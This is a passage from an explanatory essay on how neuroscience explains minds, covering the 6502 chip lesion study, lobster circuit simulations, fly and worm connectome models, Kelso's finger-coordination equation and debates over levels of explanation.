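Their first experiment imitated studies of brain damage. They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the chip still got as far as drawing the first picture of each game. In 1,565 cases it made no difference, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (These add up to 3,511, so one of the figures must be slightly off.)

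A neuroscientist who found 186 neurons like that might well name them after the behaviours they affect, and Jonas and Kording jokingly suggest that there may be "a Donkey Kong transistor". Marr's cash register shows what is wrong with the name. Suppose the part that carries the 1 breaks. The register still adds $2.00 and $1.00 correctly, but for $2.75 and $1.50 it gives $3.25 instead of $4.25. Someone who tested only these two bills might conclude that the part was only for adding $2.75 and $1.50, when in fact every sum with a carry depends on it. Similarly, a transistor may belong to an adder that only one of the three games depends on before drawing its first picture.

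The 1,565 harmless cases are no easier to interpret. Those transistors may matter later in the game, or they may have been on at the crucial moments anyway.

Jonas and Kording then tried other standard methods, and the results often looked strikingly like results from brains.

| What they analysed | What they found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in one region of the chip | Several "types" of transistor, one of which stores data between ticks of the clock | All the transistors are physically of one type |
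| Each transistor's response to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong preference for certain brightnesses | The five they show have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average activity of each region | Rhythms that differ from region to region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of sums, on the other registers | The accumulator does influence them |
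| Patterns across all 3,510 transistors | Patterns that match the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip computes |

The transistors' apparent responses to brightness probably arose because the games go through stages. If the screen is brighter at one stage, any transistor that is busier at that stage will seem to respond to brightness.

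Some of the findings are correct, and an engineer could use them. But Jonas and Kording recognised the clock only because they compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Someone who had never heard of a clock signal would not have known that this rhythm was different from the many others.

### Are brains easier to understand than chips?

When Jonas presented this work at a workshop, some neuroscientists loved it and others told him he was attacking a straw man (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Science News, 2016). One critic, Terrence Sejnowski, pointed out that a chip can run any number of programs, while in the brain "the software is the hardware". This is a good objection to the lesion experiment. No transistor could be specific to Donkey Kong, because the game is stored outside the processor. But an animal stores what it has learned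 in the connections between its neurons, so some neurons could be specific to one behaviour.

A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, takes this further. Engineers keep the layers of a computer separate so that they can redesign the transistors without rewriting the games, but nobody can redesign one layer of a brain that way. Learning changes the brain's connections gradually, according to how well the whole animal does, and the post suggests that this ties the activity of individual parts more closely to things in the world. For example, neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Artificial neural networks also learn gradually, and researchers using similar methods have found many units in them that people can interpret and use to steer the network.

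So the methods may well work better on brains than on chips. But the post doesn't conclude that neuroscientists understand brains. Finding a neuron that tracks something, and even changing behaviour by stimulating that neuron, isn't enough to explain how the brain produces the behaviour.

Lesions can also be harder to interpret in brains. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster describes an experiment in which researchers used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae. When they destroyed an area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often. Benster thinks a neuroscientist could do better on the chip by stimulating its parts instead of breaking them. She could learn what one transistor does, then a gate, then an adder, and build up the engineer's account. To do this with a brain, she would have to know what its modules are, and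 nobody knows whether it has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's.

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) object to the behaviour Jonas and Kording chose to simulate, which was ten seconds of each game with nobody playing. Krakauer and colleagues think a recording of a whole game with a player wouldn't have helped either, unless the researchers also had a hypothesis about what the chip has to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the characters move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip achieves this.

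Jonas and Kording left out the player for practical reasons. Their simulator ran about a thousand times slower than the real chip, so ten seconds of a game took roughly three hours. They agree with much of the criticism. They say their lesions would have meant more if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that chips contain them.

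Studying the game would help, but it wouldn't reveal how this machine works. Pong, an early arcade game, had no processor or program. Its designer wired the game directly into the circuits. An engineer who had only watched Donkey Kong might design a machine like Pong, and she wouldn't guess that the 6502 could also run a spreadsheet.

### Twenty million versions of a lobster's stomach

In crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about 30 nerve cells called the stomatogastric ganglion controls the stomach muscles. Neuroscientists know which of these cells connect to which. One circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells, PD, LP and PY, fire in turn. A pacemaker cell fires together with the PD cells, and their firing inhibits the other two groups. When they stop, the LP cells recover first, then the PY cells.

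Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely an animal has to set the properties of this circuit. They simulated a simplified version with three model cells and seven connections. Four of the connections could have any of five strengths, and the other three any of six. There were five versions of each of two cells and six versions of the third. They ran all 5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000 combinations.

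In 4,047,375 of these circuits, about 20%, the cells fired in the right order. Prinz and her colleagues then compared these circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features of the rhythm, such as the lengths of the cycle and of each burst. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features were within the normal range for lobsters.

These half a million or so circuits have very little else in common. They include every combination of the model cells, and six of the seven connections take every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, is almost always weak, as it is in real animals. Two circuits can produce nearly the same rhythm even if many of their settings differ at least threefold, because a change in one setting can make up for a change in another. Circuits with identical connections can also produce completely different rhythms if their cells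 differ, so a wiring diagram doesn't determine the rhythm even if it gives the strength of every connection.

Suppose a neuroscientist measured every property of one lobster's circuit. She could reproduce that lobster's rhythm but couldn't tell which of her measurements mattered. She might decide that a strong connection was essential, even though the next lobster produced the rhythm without it. Prinz and colleagues compared millions of crude model circuits and found that the connection from LP to PY has to be weak and that the pacemaker largely sets the speed.

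The simulations by Prinz and colleagues don't show how much real lobsters vary. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can show this at all. Prinz and colleagues note that a real circuit also has to work when chemicals change its cells and connections, which could rule out many of the 452,516 model circuits. Later simulations have refined the result more than overturned it. For example, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the rhythm survives changes to the connections better than changes to the cells.

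### Worms and flies

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. Three decades later, Krakauer and colleagues still described our understanding of how this wiring produces the worm's behaviour as "frustratingly incomplete". Part of the problem, as in the lobster, is that a connectome often isn't enough to predict how a network will behave if nobody knows the properties of its neurons, as *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) points out. When researchers measured how signals spread through the worm, the results differed from what its anatomy suggested.

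BAAIWorm, the best-known recent simulation of the worm, links a model of its nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings. What the simulated worm senses affects how it moves, and its movements change what it senses next. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) warns that BAAIWorm models one kind of behaviour and is not a digital copy of the whole nervous system.

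Given the results for the worm and the lobster, knowing the wiring has worked surprisingly well for the fruit fly. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate about 127,400 of them, with more than 50 million connections. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes how they did it.

Each model neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. It adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a neuron loses half its total at each step and fires at 10. If it receives 6 at every step, its total goes from 6 to 9 to 10.5, and it fires on the third step. If it receives 4, its total rises towards 8 and it never fires.

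In the fly model, the number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical the first neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the second. Shiu and colleagues also adjusted the model to fit one known fact about feeding, that when sugar-tasting neurons fire 100 times a second, a neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model then predicted which other neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of its predictions.

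Wiring was useful for the fly but explains little of the lobster's rhythm, probably in part because the questions were different. A wiring diagram shows the paths from taste to muscle, which largely determine which neurons can make a fly extend its proboscis. The order and timing of bursts in a lobster's stomach depend much more on how each cell recovers from inhibition.

In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings (*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, 2026). A similar map now exists for a female. Neuroscientists have quickly begun to connect these maps to simulated bodies.

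At a conference in November 2026, Mason McGill presented a model in which the fly's motor neurons drive 96 leg muscles, and thousands of bristles and other sensors send signals back. Xu Yue (2026) writes in the Chinese news report *Scientists Use Brain Map to Predict the Movement of a Virtual Fruit Fly* that when the researchers prompted the simulated fly to turn, a group of neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like that of a living fly. Activating the same neurons while the simulated fly walked straight made it turn.

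This model uses machine learning, so it is hard to say how much of its success comes from the wiring. *The cyborg fly* (2026) cites a critique that found even a worm's connectome can steer a fly's body if a program learns to translate the connectome's activity into movements. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found similar problems with the virtual flies that people posted online after the release of the male connectome, and concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had trained heavily on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

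Researchers can check how much the wiring contributes by leaving it untrained, as *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* does, or by comparing it with artificial networks that lack the fly's particular wiring, as *The cyborg fly* does. *The cyborg fly* also tests replacing the devices that move the simulated body. The fly's reflexes still worked after the change, but its coordination needed artificial help.

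Training can sometimes help, though. In 2024 McGill and others built a network with the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect moving objects, which they guessed was that part's function. The activity it predicted for individual neurons matched recordings from real flies. The wiring didn't specify the neurons' properties, and many other networks could have done the same task, but combining the wiring with the task was enough to predict the activity.

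### Would a perfect simulation be understanding?

Jonas and Kording's chip study suggests that these simulations wouldn't be enough for understanding, even if nobody could tell a simulated fly's behaviour from a real one's. They had an accurate simulation of the chip from the start, but their methods still didn't lead them to the engineer's account of it.

Their chip simulator case is a problem for the ability view, which equates understanding with correct what-if reasoning. Unlike the city planner with her sealed box, someone who uses the simulator knows the rule that every transistor follows and can trace any result back step by step, so it is unclear what the simulator's user is still missing.

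She can use the simulator to find out what would happen if transistor 2,017 were stuck. To find out what would happen if the player had five lives instead of three, she would have to put the question in terms of the states of transistors and wires, which are the simulator's only inputs and outputs. She would need to know which parts of memory hold the number of lives and how the machine encodes numbers, which the simulator doesn't show. On the ability view, we can therefore say that she understands the effects of broken transistors very well and the computation hardly at all.

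Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, reach a similar conclusion about brains. They would be reluctant to say they understood how the brain produces behaviour if they could predict that behaviour only by running a detailed simulation. They borrow a test from Feynman, who thought people understand a theory's equations if they can say something about the solutions without solving them. De Regt's test of intelligibility is much the same. For example, we can tell without a simulation that if a pipe narrows to half its area, the water in it has to flow twice as fast, because the same amount must pass every second.

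To pass this test for brains, Gao and Ganguli want a hierarchy of models with different amounts of biological detail. Each model would predict some aspects of behaviour, and neuroscientists would learn which details matter for which behaviour by moving between models. The fly model is a step in this direction, as it leaves out nearly all the chemistry inside a neuron. Its success suggests that most of that chemistry makes little difference to which neurons drive feeding.

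Gao and Ganguli also doubt that neuroscientists always need to record every neuron. In many experiments the activity of hundreds of neurons follows a few simple patterns, and they argue that this is often because the task is simple. A monkey that only reaches in eight directions can't show much of what its brain can do, however many neurons researchers record. They calculate that the number of neurons needed to recover the patterns grows with the logarithm of a measure of the task's complexity. If that measure rises from 100 to 10,000 and nothing else changes, researchers need only twice as many neurons. A more complex task may therefore teach them more than recording more neurons would.

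Coward (2024), in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena in terms of neuron activity*, starts from the fact that people understand computers, some of which have more transistors than a brain has neurons. No designer pictures all the transistors at once. A designer can follow what happens when someone types a capital A, from beginning to end, as an exchange between a few large modules, such as the keyboard interface, the processor and the memory. This description is approximate. To describe one step more precisely, she looks inside a module, but then she can follow only that step. She switches between levels, and at each one she has no more to think about than a person can manage.

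This works only if she can translate between the levels. Coward thinks computer designers can do so because they describe every level using the same two kinds of process, instructions and the reading or writing of data. An instruction at one level is a sequence of smaller instructions at the level below. He adds that modules don't correspond to the things users do with a computer, since each module serves many features and each feature uses many modules. For the same reason, no transistors are specific to a single game such as Donkey Kong.

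Coward argues that natural selection has given brains modules, as computers have, though he doesn't think the two work alike. Sharing resources saves neurons, and modules limit how far a change in one disrupts the rest. He proposes that the brain has two kinds of process, detecting conditions and recommending behaviours. The cortex detects conditions, such as the sight of a dog, and each condition counts for or against various behaviours. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, add up these recommendations and select the strongest. At a much lower level, a single neuron detects a condition when enough of its inputs are active, and the strength of its connection to another neuron is the weight of its recommendation.

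His account of how people understand computers is convincing, and it explains what the user of a perfect simulation lacks. His proposal for the brain is harder to assess. "Detecting a condition" and "recommending a behaviour" are so general that they also describe a thermostat, so being able to use them at every level doesn't show that the brain's levels fit together as a computer's do. A better test would be whether his translations predict something new, such as which memories a person would lose if particular connections weakened.

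It is also possible that parts of the brain have no simpler description. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) discusses the view that neural networks are too distributed for anyone to summarise what they do. If that were true of a whole brain, we might be able to answer any question about it with a perfect simulation, but we would have to run the simulation every time. It isn't true of the lobster's stomach. Someone who knows that the pacemaker sets the speed can predict, without a simulation, that a faster pacemaker will usually produce a faster rhythm.

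## Is one level of explanation privileged in the study of minds?

The lobster's pacemaker is part of its nervous system, so most people would accept that it helps to explain the stomach rhythm. The best-known model of rhythm in human movement leaves out nerves and muscles, and researchers disagree about whether it explains anything because they hold different views about which level matters most in the study of minds. Some start from the task a mind has to perform, some hold that only mechanisms explain, some think psychology can explain behaviour without waiting for neuroscience, and others think no level comes first.

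### Two moving fingers

It is easy to bend one index finger while straightening the other at a slow pace. As you speed up, your fingers will probably start to bend and straighten together, even though you didn't decide to change. The neuroscientist Scott Kelso studied this switch in the early 1980s. People who start by moving their fingers together don't switch to alternating at any speed, and people who have switched don't switch back when they slow down.

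Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A theoretical model of phase transitions in human hand movements*, described the switch with a single variable, φ. This is the phase difference, or how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is zero when the fingers move together and 180°, or π radians, when they alternate. It changes at the rate

dφ/d*t* = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ.

Here *a* and *b* are positive numbers, and *b*/*a* gets smaller as the fingers speed up.

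The equation is about the simplest one that fits the facts. It needs both terms because alternating would never be stable with only the first, and the two patterns would be equally stable at every speed with only the second. There are no cosines because it shouldn't matter which finger we count as the first, and swapping the fingers turns φ into −φ.

When φ is exactly π, both sines are zero and the fingers go on alternating. To see whether the pattern survives a small disturbance, let φ = π + *x*, where *x* is small. Then sin φ is about −*x* and sin 2φ is about 2*x*, so

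d*x*/d*t* ≈ *ax* − 4*bx* = (*a* − 4*b*)*x*.

If *b*/*a* is more than 1/4, the bracket is negative and the disturbance dies away. If *b*/*a* falls below 1/4, the bracket is positive, and the slightest disturbance grows until the fingers are moving together. Near φ = 0, the same steps give d*x*/d*t* ≈ −(*a* + 4*b*)*x*, so the disturbance always shrinks. This is why slowing down doesn't bring the alternating pattern back.

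We can get more out of the equation by putting in some numbers. Suppose *a* is 1 per second.

| *b*/*a* | What happens to a small disturbance of the alternating pattern | Largest disturbance the pattern survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (slow) | It halves every 0.35 seconds | 71° |
| 0.5 | It halves every 0.7 seconds | 60° |
| 0.3 | It halves every 3.5 seconds | 34° |
| 0.2 (fast) | It doubles every 3.5 seconds | None |

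The last column comes from a third point at which φ doesn't change, where cos φ = −*a*/4*b*. A push past that point sends the fingers to the other pattern.

So people should recover from a nudge more and more slowly as they approach the switch. Small random disturbances should also build up and make the fingers less steady. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, stress predictions like these because a model that only reproduces the facts its makers built into it isn't worth much. They contrast their model with the idea that the brain stores movements as programs and changes programs above a certain speed, like an automatic gearbox. That idea gives no reason to expect a warning before the switch. Kelso (2025) says in *The motionable mind* that the times at which people switch match the model's predictions.

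We can therefore use the model to answer several what-if questions about speeding up, slowing down and nudging a finger. To predict the speed at which a particular person will switch, we first have to measure how *b*/*a* depends on speed for that person. We can't use the model to predict what would happen if we numbed one finger or cut a connection between the two halves of the brain. It also doesn't explain why people favour moving their fingers together, because Haken and his colleagues chose the sign of *a* to fit that fact.

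They also derived the equation from a model of two oscillators, one for each finger. As the fingers move faster, their swings get smaller, which lowers *b*/*a*. This explains why speed matters, but it still leaves open what the oscillators are made of.

### Starting from the task

Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Nobody can understand why feathers and wings have the shapes they do without knowing some aerodynamics. Similarly, he thought, neuroscientists can't understand the activity of a group of neurons, however much of it they record, unless they know what problem the neurons solve.

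In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson turned this idea into a method called rational analysis. A researcher works out what a mental ability is for and what the environment is like, assuming as little as possible about the mechanism behind it, then calculates the best behaviour and compares it with what people do. Anderson and Lael Schooler applied this to forgetting. They counted words in newspaper headlines and found that the longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day. The chance fell along a curve much like the one for forgetting. So people seem to forget things at about the rate they stop needing them, and we can see why that is useful without knowing how the brain does it.

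Many later models of this kind are Bayesian, meaning they combine new evidence with how likely each possibility was beforehand. For example, a picture of a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could show a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. If bumps and dents are equally common and light comes from above 90% of the time, the disc is a bump with probability 0.9. In a place where dents were four times as common as bumps, the probability would be 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.69. The model can therefore be used to answer what-if questions about people who grew up in different surroundings.

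Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised this approach in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They compared its more extreme supporters to the behaviourists, who also tried to explain behaviour without describing what goes on inside the mind. They complained that modellers ignore evidence about mental processes and rarely measure the environment. If people saw our disc as a bump only 69% of the time, a modeller could explain this by assuming that dents are four times as common. A model that flexible can fit almost any result unless somebody measures how common dents are.

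Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) offered a way to bring the mind's mechanisms back into the explanation. In their resource-rational analysis, they look for the best use of limited time and computing power, rather than the best behaviour for a mind without limits.

For example, suppose one of two routes home is faster on 70% of days. A commuter chooses between them by recalling a few past days at random and taking the route that was faster on most of them. If she recalls one day, she picks the better route 70% of the time. With three days this rises to 78%, and with five to 84%. Suppose she gets 10 points for the right choice and loses half a point for each day she recalls. On average she gets 6.5 points by recalling one day, 6.3 by recalling three and 5.9 by recalling five. So her best strategy can be one that picks the worse route 30% of the time.

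In *Levels of biological plausibility*, Love (2020) doubts that this really joins two levels. He argues that a procedure that only approximates the best answer isn't a way of computing it, just as a procedure that doesn't sort properly isn't a sorting procedure. Its results may also fit some other goal better. Our commuter takes each route exactly as often as it is the faster one, which is also what she would do if she aimed to match those frequencies. Her choices so far don't show which aim she has.

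An experimenter could test whether a commuter is economising on effort or matching frequencies by increasing the reward for the right choice. If the right choice were worth 100 points, recalling five days would earn about 81 points and recalling one only 69.5. A commuter economising on effort would therefore recall more days and make fewer mistakes, while one matching frequencies would not change. So experiments can help with Love's problem. But the number of days worth recalling depends on how much effort each one takes to recall, which is a fact about the commuter's memory and not her journey, so resource-rational analysis doesn't explain behaviour from the task alone.

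It is also hard to explain how she came to have such a good strategy, because finding the best use of limited resources can take more computing than the original task. Colombo and Knauff (2020), in *Editors’ Review and Introduction*, summarise an argument by Patricia Rich and others that attributing the strategy to evolution only moves the difficulty, since evolution would have had to find it instead.

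The switch in Kelso's finger experiment is hard to explain by starting from the task. If the task is to alternate in time with a metronome, the best solution is to alternate at every speed, so switching is a failure. Kelso also told his participants not to resist if the pattern began to change, which makes it hard to say what their task was. A resource-rational theorist could suppose that alternating takes too much effort at high speed, but then the effort explains the switch, and someone has to measure it. Marr could have accepted this, since he also didn't explain afterimages by what vision is for.

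### Only mechanisms explain

In a play by Molière, a doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is only a grander way of saying that it puts people to sleep. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, think it is just as uninformative to say that the hippocampus encodes memories because that is its function. To explain more, we have to say something about what is inside the opium or the hippocampus.

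Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver (2011) apply this to psychology. Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler ones. For example, they divide remembering a phone number into storing it and repeating it. Piccinini and Craver regard such an explanation as a sketch of a mechanism, which neuroscientists will complete by finding the parts that store and repeat the number. David Kaplan and Craver set a similar condition for mathematical models in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The simulated fly brain meets this condition because its connection strengths represent numbers of synapses. The finger model does not, since φ represents the behaviour to be explained.

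The condition is weaker than some of its critics think. Siegel and Craver say that a model doesn't have to include every detail of the mechanism, and that adding details doesn't always make it explain more. They also apply the condition only to questions about what goes on inside a system, not to questions about what led up to an event. Suppose Anna's balloon pops after she heats it with a hairdryer. The gas law helps to explain why it popped, because we can use it to work out how much less the balloon would have expanded if she had heated it less. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, which is a question about what goes on inside the gas. It is only a more exact statement of that fact.

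The same applies to the fingers. If Anna's fingers switch halfway through an experiment, the equation helps explain why, because they would have kept alternating if the metronome hadn't sped up. But repeating the equation doesn't help explain why people's fingers follow it.

This distinction removes much of the apparent conflict. Siegel and Craver also apply it to Bayesian models. Such a model can explain why someone saw a bump rather than a dent, but not what in the visual system makes it behave roughly as Bayes's rule requires.

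Kelso and his colleagues have since studied the brain activity that goes with the finger movements, and Kaplan and Craver took this as a sign that even Kelso now wants mechanisms. Lamb and Chemero (2014), in *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science*, disagree. The brain model treats the surface of the brain as a continuous sheet through which waves of activity spread. One region responds to the metronome, one drives the finger and one senses its movement. They argue that this isn't a mechanism, because nobody can describe what one region does without referring to the others. They compare the regions to three drops that fall into a puddle at once and make a single pattern of ripples.

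They think researchers learn something different from the brain model. If the same kind of equation describes both the fingers and the brain, the equation probably doesn't depend much on what either is made of.

Lamb and Chemero seem right about the second point but not the first, because parts that affect each other strongly are still parts. In Schelling's row of eight agents, nobody can predict where one agent will end up without considering the rest, yet the agents and their rule explain why the row separates. A neuroscientist can likewise use the brain model to work out what would happen if the region that responds to the metronome went silent. That is enough for the model to count as mechanistic by Siegel and Craver's undemanding standard. In *Moving parts*, Kaplan argues more generally that such equations are a good way to describe how a mechanism's activities unfold over time.

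### Psychology on its own terms

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic argument for the independence of psychology in 1974, using an example from economics. According to Gresham's law, bad money drives out good. Money can be coins, banknotes, strings of shells or a signature on a cheque, and these have nothing physical in common that sets them apart from everything else. So no law of physics corresponds to Gresham's law, even though every payment is a physical event. Fodor thought the same was true of psychology, because different physical states could all be the same belief. Philosophers call this multiple realisation.

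Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 with the example of jade, which is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who has tested only jadeite has no good reason to expect nephrite to behave the same way. Kim argued that if a belief can be any of several very different physical states, there is equally little reason to expect one law to cover them all.

We have to find out case by case whether such a law exists. The lobster's stomach rhythm supports Fodor, since very different circuits can produce it. The finger equation supports him even more strongly. Fuchs and Kelso report that it also describes how people coordinate an arm with a leg, and how two people coordinate their movements while watching each other. Two people don't share a nervous system, so the law can't depend on any particular connection in the brain.

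Lauren Ross (2014) argues in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* that some models explain this kind of similarity, and that the mechanists' account excludes them. Her example is nerve cells that have different molecular parts but start to fire in the same way as their input increases. Mathematicians can show that detailed models of such cells all reduce to one simple model near the point where firing starts. This reduction explains why the differences between the cells don't matter there, which a description of any one cell wouldn't explain.

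Something similar is probably true of the fingers. Any two similar oscillators that affect each other equally will follow an equation with only sine terms, for the reason given earlier, and the first two such terms are often enough. This helps explain why the same law turns up in such different places, but it also makes the law's success poor evidence about the brain. Two people swinging their legs in time will lose each other's rhythm if they close their eyes, while one person can coordinate two fingers with closed eyes. The equation is the same in both cases, so it doesn't capture this difference.

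Daniel Weiskopf defends the independence of psychology in a different way, arguing in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* that a psychological model can fully explain a psychological phenomenon even if it doesn't specify where in the brain anything happens. His main example is Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, the system that holds a phone number in mind long enough to dial it. One of its components, the phonological loop, has a store that holds sounds briefly and an inner voice that refreshes them. The inner voice also turns written words into sounds so they can enter the store.

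The model explains a surprising range of experimental results. People find it harder to recall "man, cat, map, cab, can" in order than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", because similar sounds are easy to confuse in a store of sounds. Words with similar meanings don't cause this problem. People also remember much less if they have to keep repeating an unrelated word aloud, which occupies the inner voice. If they do this while reading the list, similar-sounding words are no harder to recall than the others, because the written words are never turned into sounds. Speech in a language they don't know disrupts their memory for written digits, but white noise doesn't, apparently because speech enters the store even when they don't want it to.

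Someone who knows the model can use it to answer new questions. For example, similar-sounding words should still be harder to remember when people hear the list while repeating an unrelated word, because heard words don't need the inner voice to get into the store.

Mechanists can reply that the store and the inner voice must be somewhere in the brain, and that the model is a sketch until somebody finds them. Weiskopf distinguishes two ways of improving a model. Psychologists can add detail in their own terms, such as what form the stored sounds take or how long they last, and neuroscientists can explain how brain cells carry out the storing. He thinks the neuroscientists' account is a new explanation of something else, and that the psychological explanation doesn't need it. When a stone breaks a window, we can explain the damage without tracing the stone back to the Big Bang. If every explanation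 were a sketch until someone explained its parts, explanations in neuroscience would be sketches too.

He also notes that Piccinini and Craver allow the parts of a mechanism to be so spread out that they "defy tidy structural description". If that still counts as a mechanism, it is hard to think of a complex physical system that isn't one, and the claim that psychologists describe mechanisms no longer rules anything out.

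Some questions that sound psychological need lower-level facts, although Weiskopf is right that no general rule makes psychological models incomplete. He discusses how a brain could keep beliefs apart from desires either by storing them separately or by storing them together with a label on each item. If the stores were separate, a single injury might take away a person's desires and spare their beliefs, but this would be much less likely with one store. So a psychologist can't tell which injuries are possible just from a diagram with separate boxes for beliefs and desires.

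Psychologists can use evidence from the brain without giving up their own kind of explanation. Love and his colleagues, for instance, used brain scans to choose between two psychological theories of how people sort things into categories, because behavioural evidence alone wasn't enough to decide between them.

The finger model does fairly well by Weiskopf's standards. He counts the elements of a model as real if researchers can detect them in several independent ways and can change them with systematic results, and experimenters can do both with the phase difference. But his defence suits the memory model better, because the store is something inside the person that helps to produce what she recalls, whereas the phase difference is what her fingers are visibly doing. So Kaplan and Craver's complaint that such models only redescribe behaviour applies somewhat better to the finger model than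 to the memory model.

The finger model can still be improved at its own level. People who try to keep the alternating pattern can do so at speeds where they would otherwise switch, and the basic equation doesn't account for this effort. Kelso discusses two remedies. One adds a term for intention that makes the pattern itself more stable. The other, which he prefers, assumes that trying reduces the random disturbances. An experimenter could compare the two by nudging a finger, without measuring neurons. If intention makes the pattern more stable, people who are trying should recover from the nudge faster. If it only reduces the disturbances, their fingers should be steadier but take just as long to recover.

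### Does any level come first?

Love thinks no level is fundamental, just as no way of measuring the brain is fundamental. A car's engine is still real even though it has parts. Lower levels contain more information, since many patterns of firing could carry the same error signal, but researchers need concepts from higher levels to use that information. Love says someone could look at brain scans all day without ever thinking of the theories of categories that the scans helped to test.

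He particularly criticizes neuroscientists who prefer a model because it is "biologically plausible". Early neural networks were considered plausible in this sense, although hardly anyone compared them with data from brains. Anderson's ACT-R, a model of thinking made of if-then rules, was considered implausible, yet researchers have used it to interpret brain activity during mental arithmetic.

Love imagines two models of how people recognise objects. One predicts recordings from the visual areas of the brain very well but learns in a way that ignores what biologists know about individual neurons. The other learns more realistically but predicts the recordings badly. It is pointless to argue about which is more plausible. Love thinks researchers should state which data they want to explain, then choose the model that predicts those data best without being so flexible that it could fit any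 data. By this standard, the equation for φ is the better model of when people's fingers switch, and the model of the brain's surface is better for recordings of brain activity.

This is sensible advice for choosing between models once people agree on the data. But Kaplan and Craver would say they want to explain why fingers follow the equation at all, and Love's procedure can't show that they are wrong to want this. Much of the argument about levels is about which questions are worth asking, and data can't settle that.

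Some researchers, including two in Colombo and Knauff's collection, think one level of explanation is privileged. The philosopher John Bickle looks for direct links between mind and molecules. His best evidence comes from experiments in which neuroscientists use light or specially designed drugs to switch chosen neurons on or off and see an animal's behaviour change. Gregor Schöner favours the level of neural populations, because he thinks the general laws of behaviour appear there.

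Bickle's experiments show that molecules can affect behaviour, but not that they are the best place to look for every explanation. Colombo and Knauff mention a study of 18 genes that scientists had often linked to depression. None was more strongly connected with it than other genes were. This shows how easily people can go wrong when they start from the smallest parts with only a rough idea of what they are trying to explain, though it doesn't show that genes are irrelevant to depression.

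Angela Potochnik and Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira (2020) go further than Love. In their view, people who look for molecules, people who look for mechanisms and people who use many kinds of model explain the same phenomena in different styles, and so pick out different patterns. These patterns cut across each other, so there is no reason to expect them to form a hierarchy. Eronen prefers to talk about scale and composition, which leads to a similar conclusion. If people use "level" in several senses, then "Which level is privileged?" is several questions and has no single answer.

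The finger model supports them. A phase difference between two fingers seems to belong somewhere above muscles and below intentions. The same quantity can also relate one person's leg to another's, which makes it social, or two regions of one brain, which makes it neural. Its level is hard to identify, and researchers have used it successfully for forty years without settling the question.

Some descriptions are still better than others for a given purpose. Suppose a woman can no longer alternate her hands after a stroke. Her physiotherapist needs to know which connections the stroke damaged, and he can't learn that from the finger equation. If she later recovers enough to alternate slowly, he may want to know how close she is to losing the pattern as she speeds up. He can find out by nudging one of her fingers and timing how long it takes to return to the pattern.

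## How are models of the mind at different levels joined?

The physiotherapist can use a scan of the damaged connections and the finger equation separately. But to predict how an injury will change the speed at which his patient loses the alternating pattern, he has to know how those connections affect *b*/*a* in the equation. Neither model contains that link. The best-known link of this kind in the study of minds joins an equation for learning to the firing of certain brain cells. Researchers have tested it for almost thirty years and still disagree about whether it holds.

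### An equation and a burst of firing

Animals learn little from a reward they already expect. Suppose a rat has learned that food follows a light. If a sound now accompanies the light and the food still comes, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking, and it suggests that animals learn from errors in their predictions.

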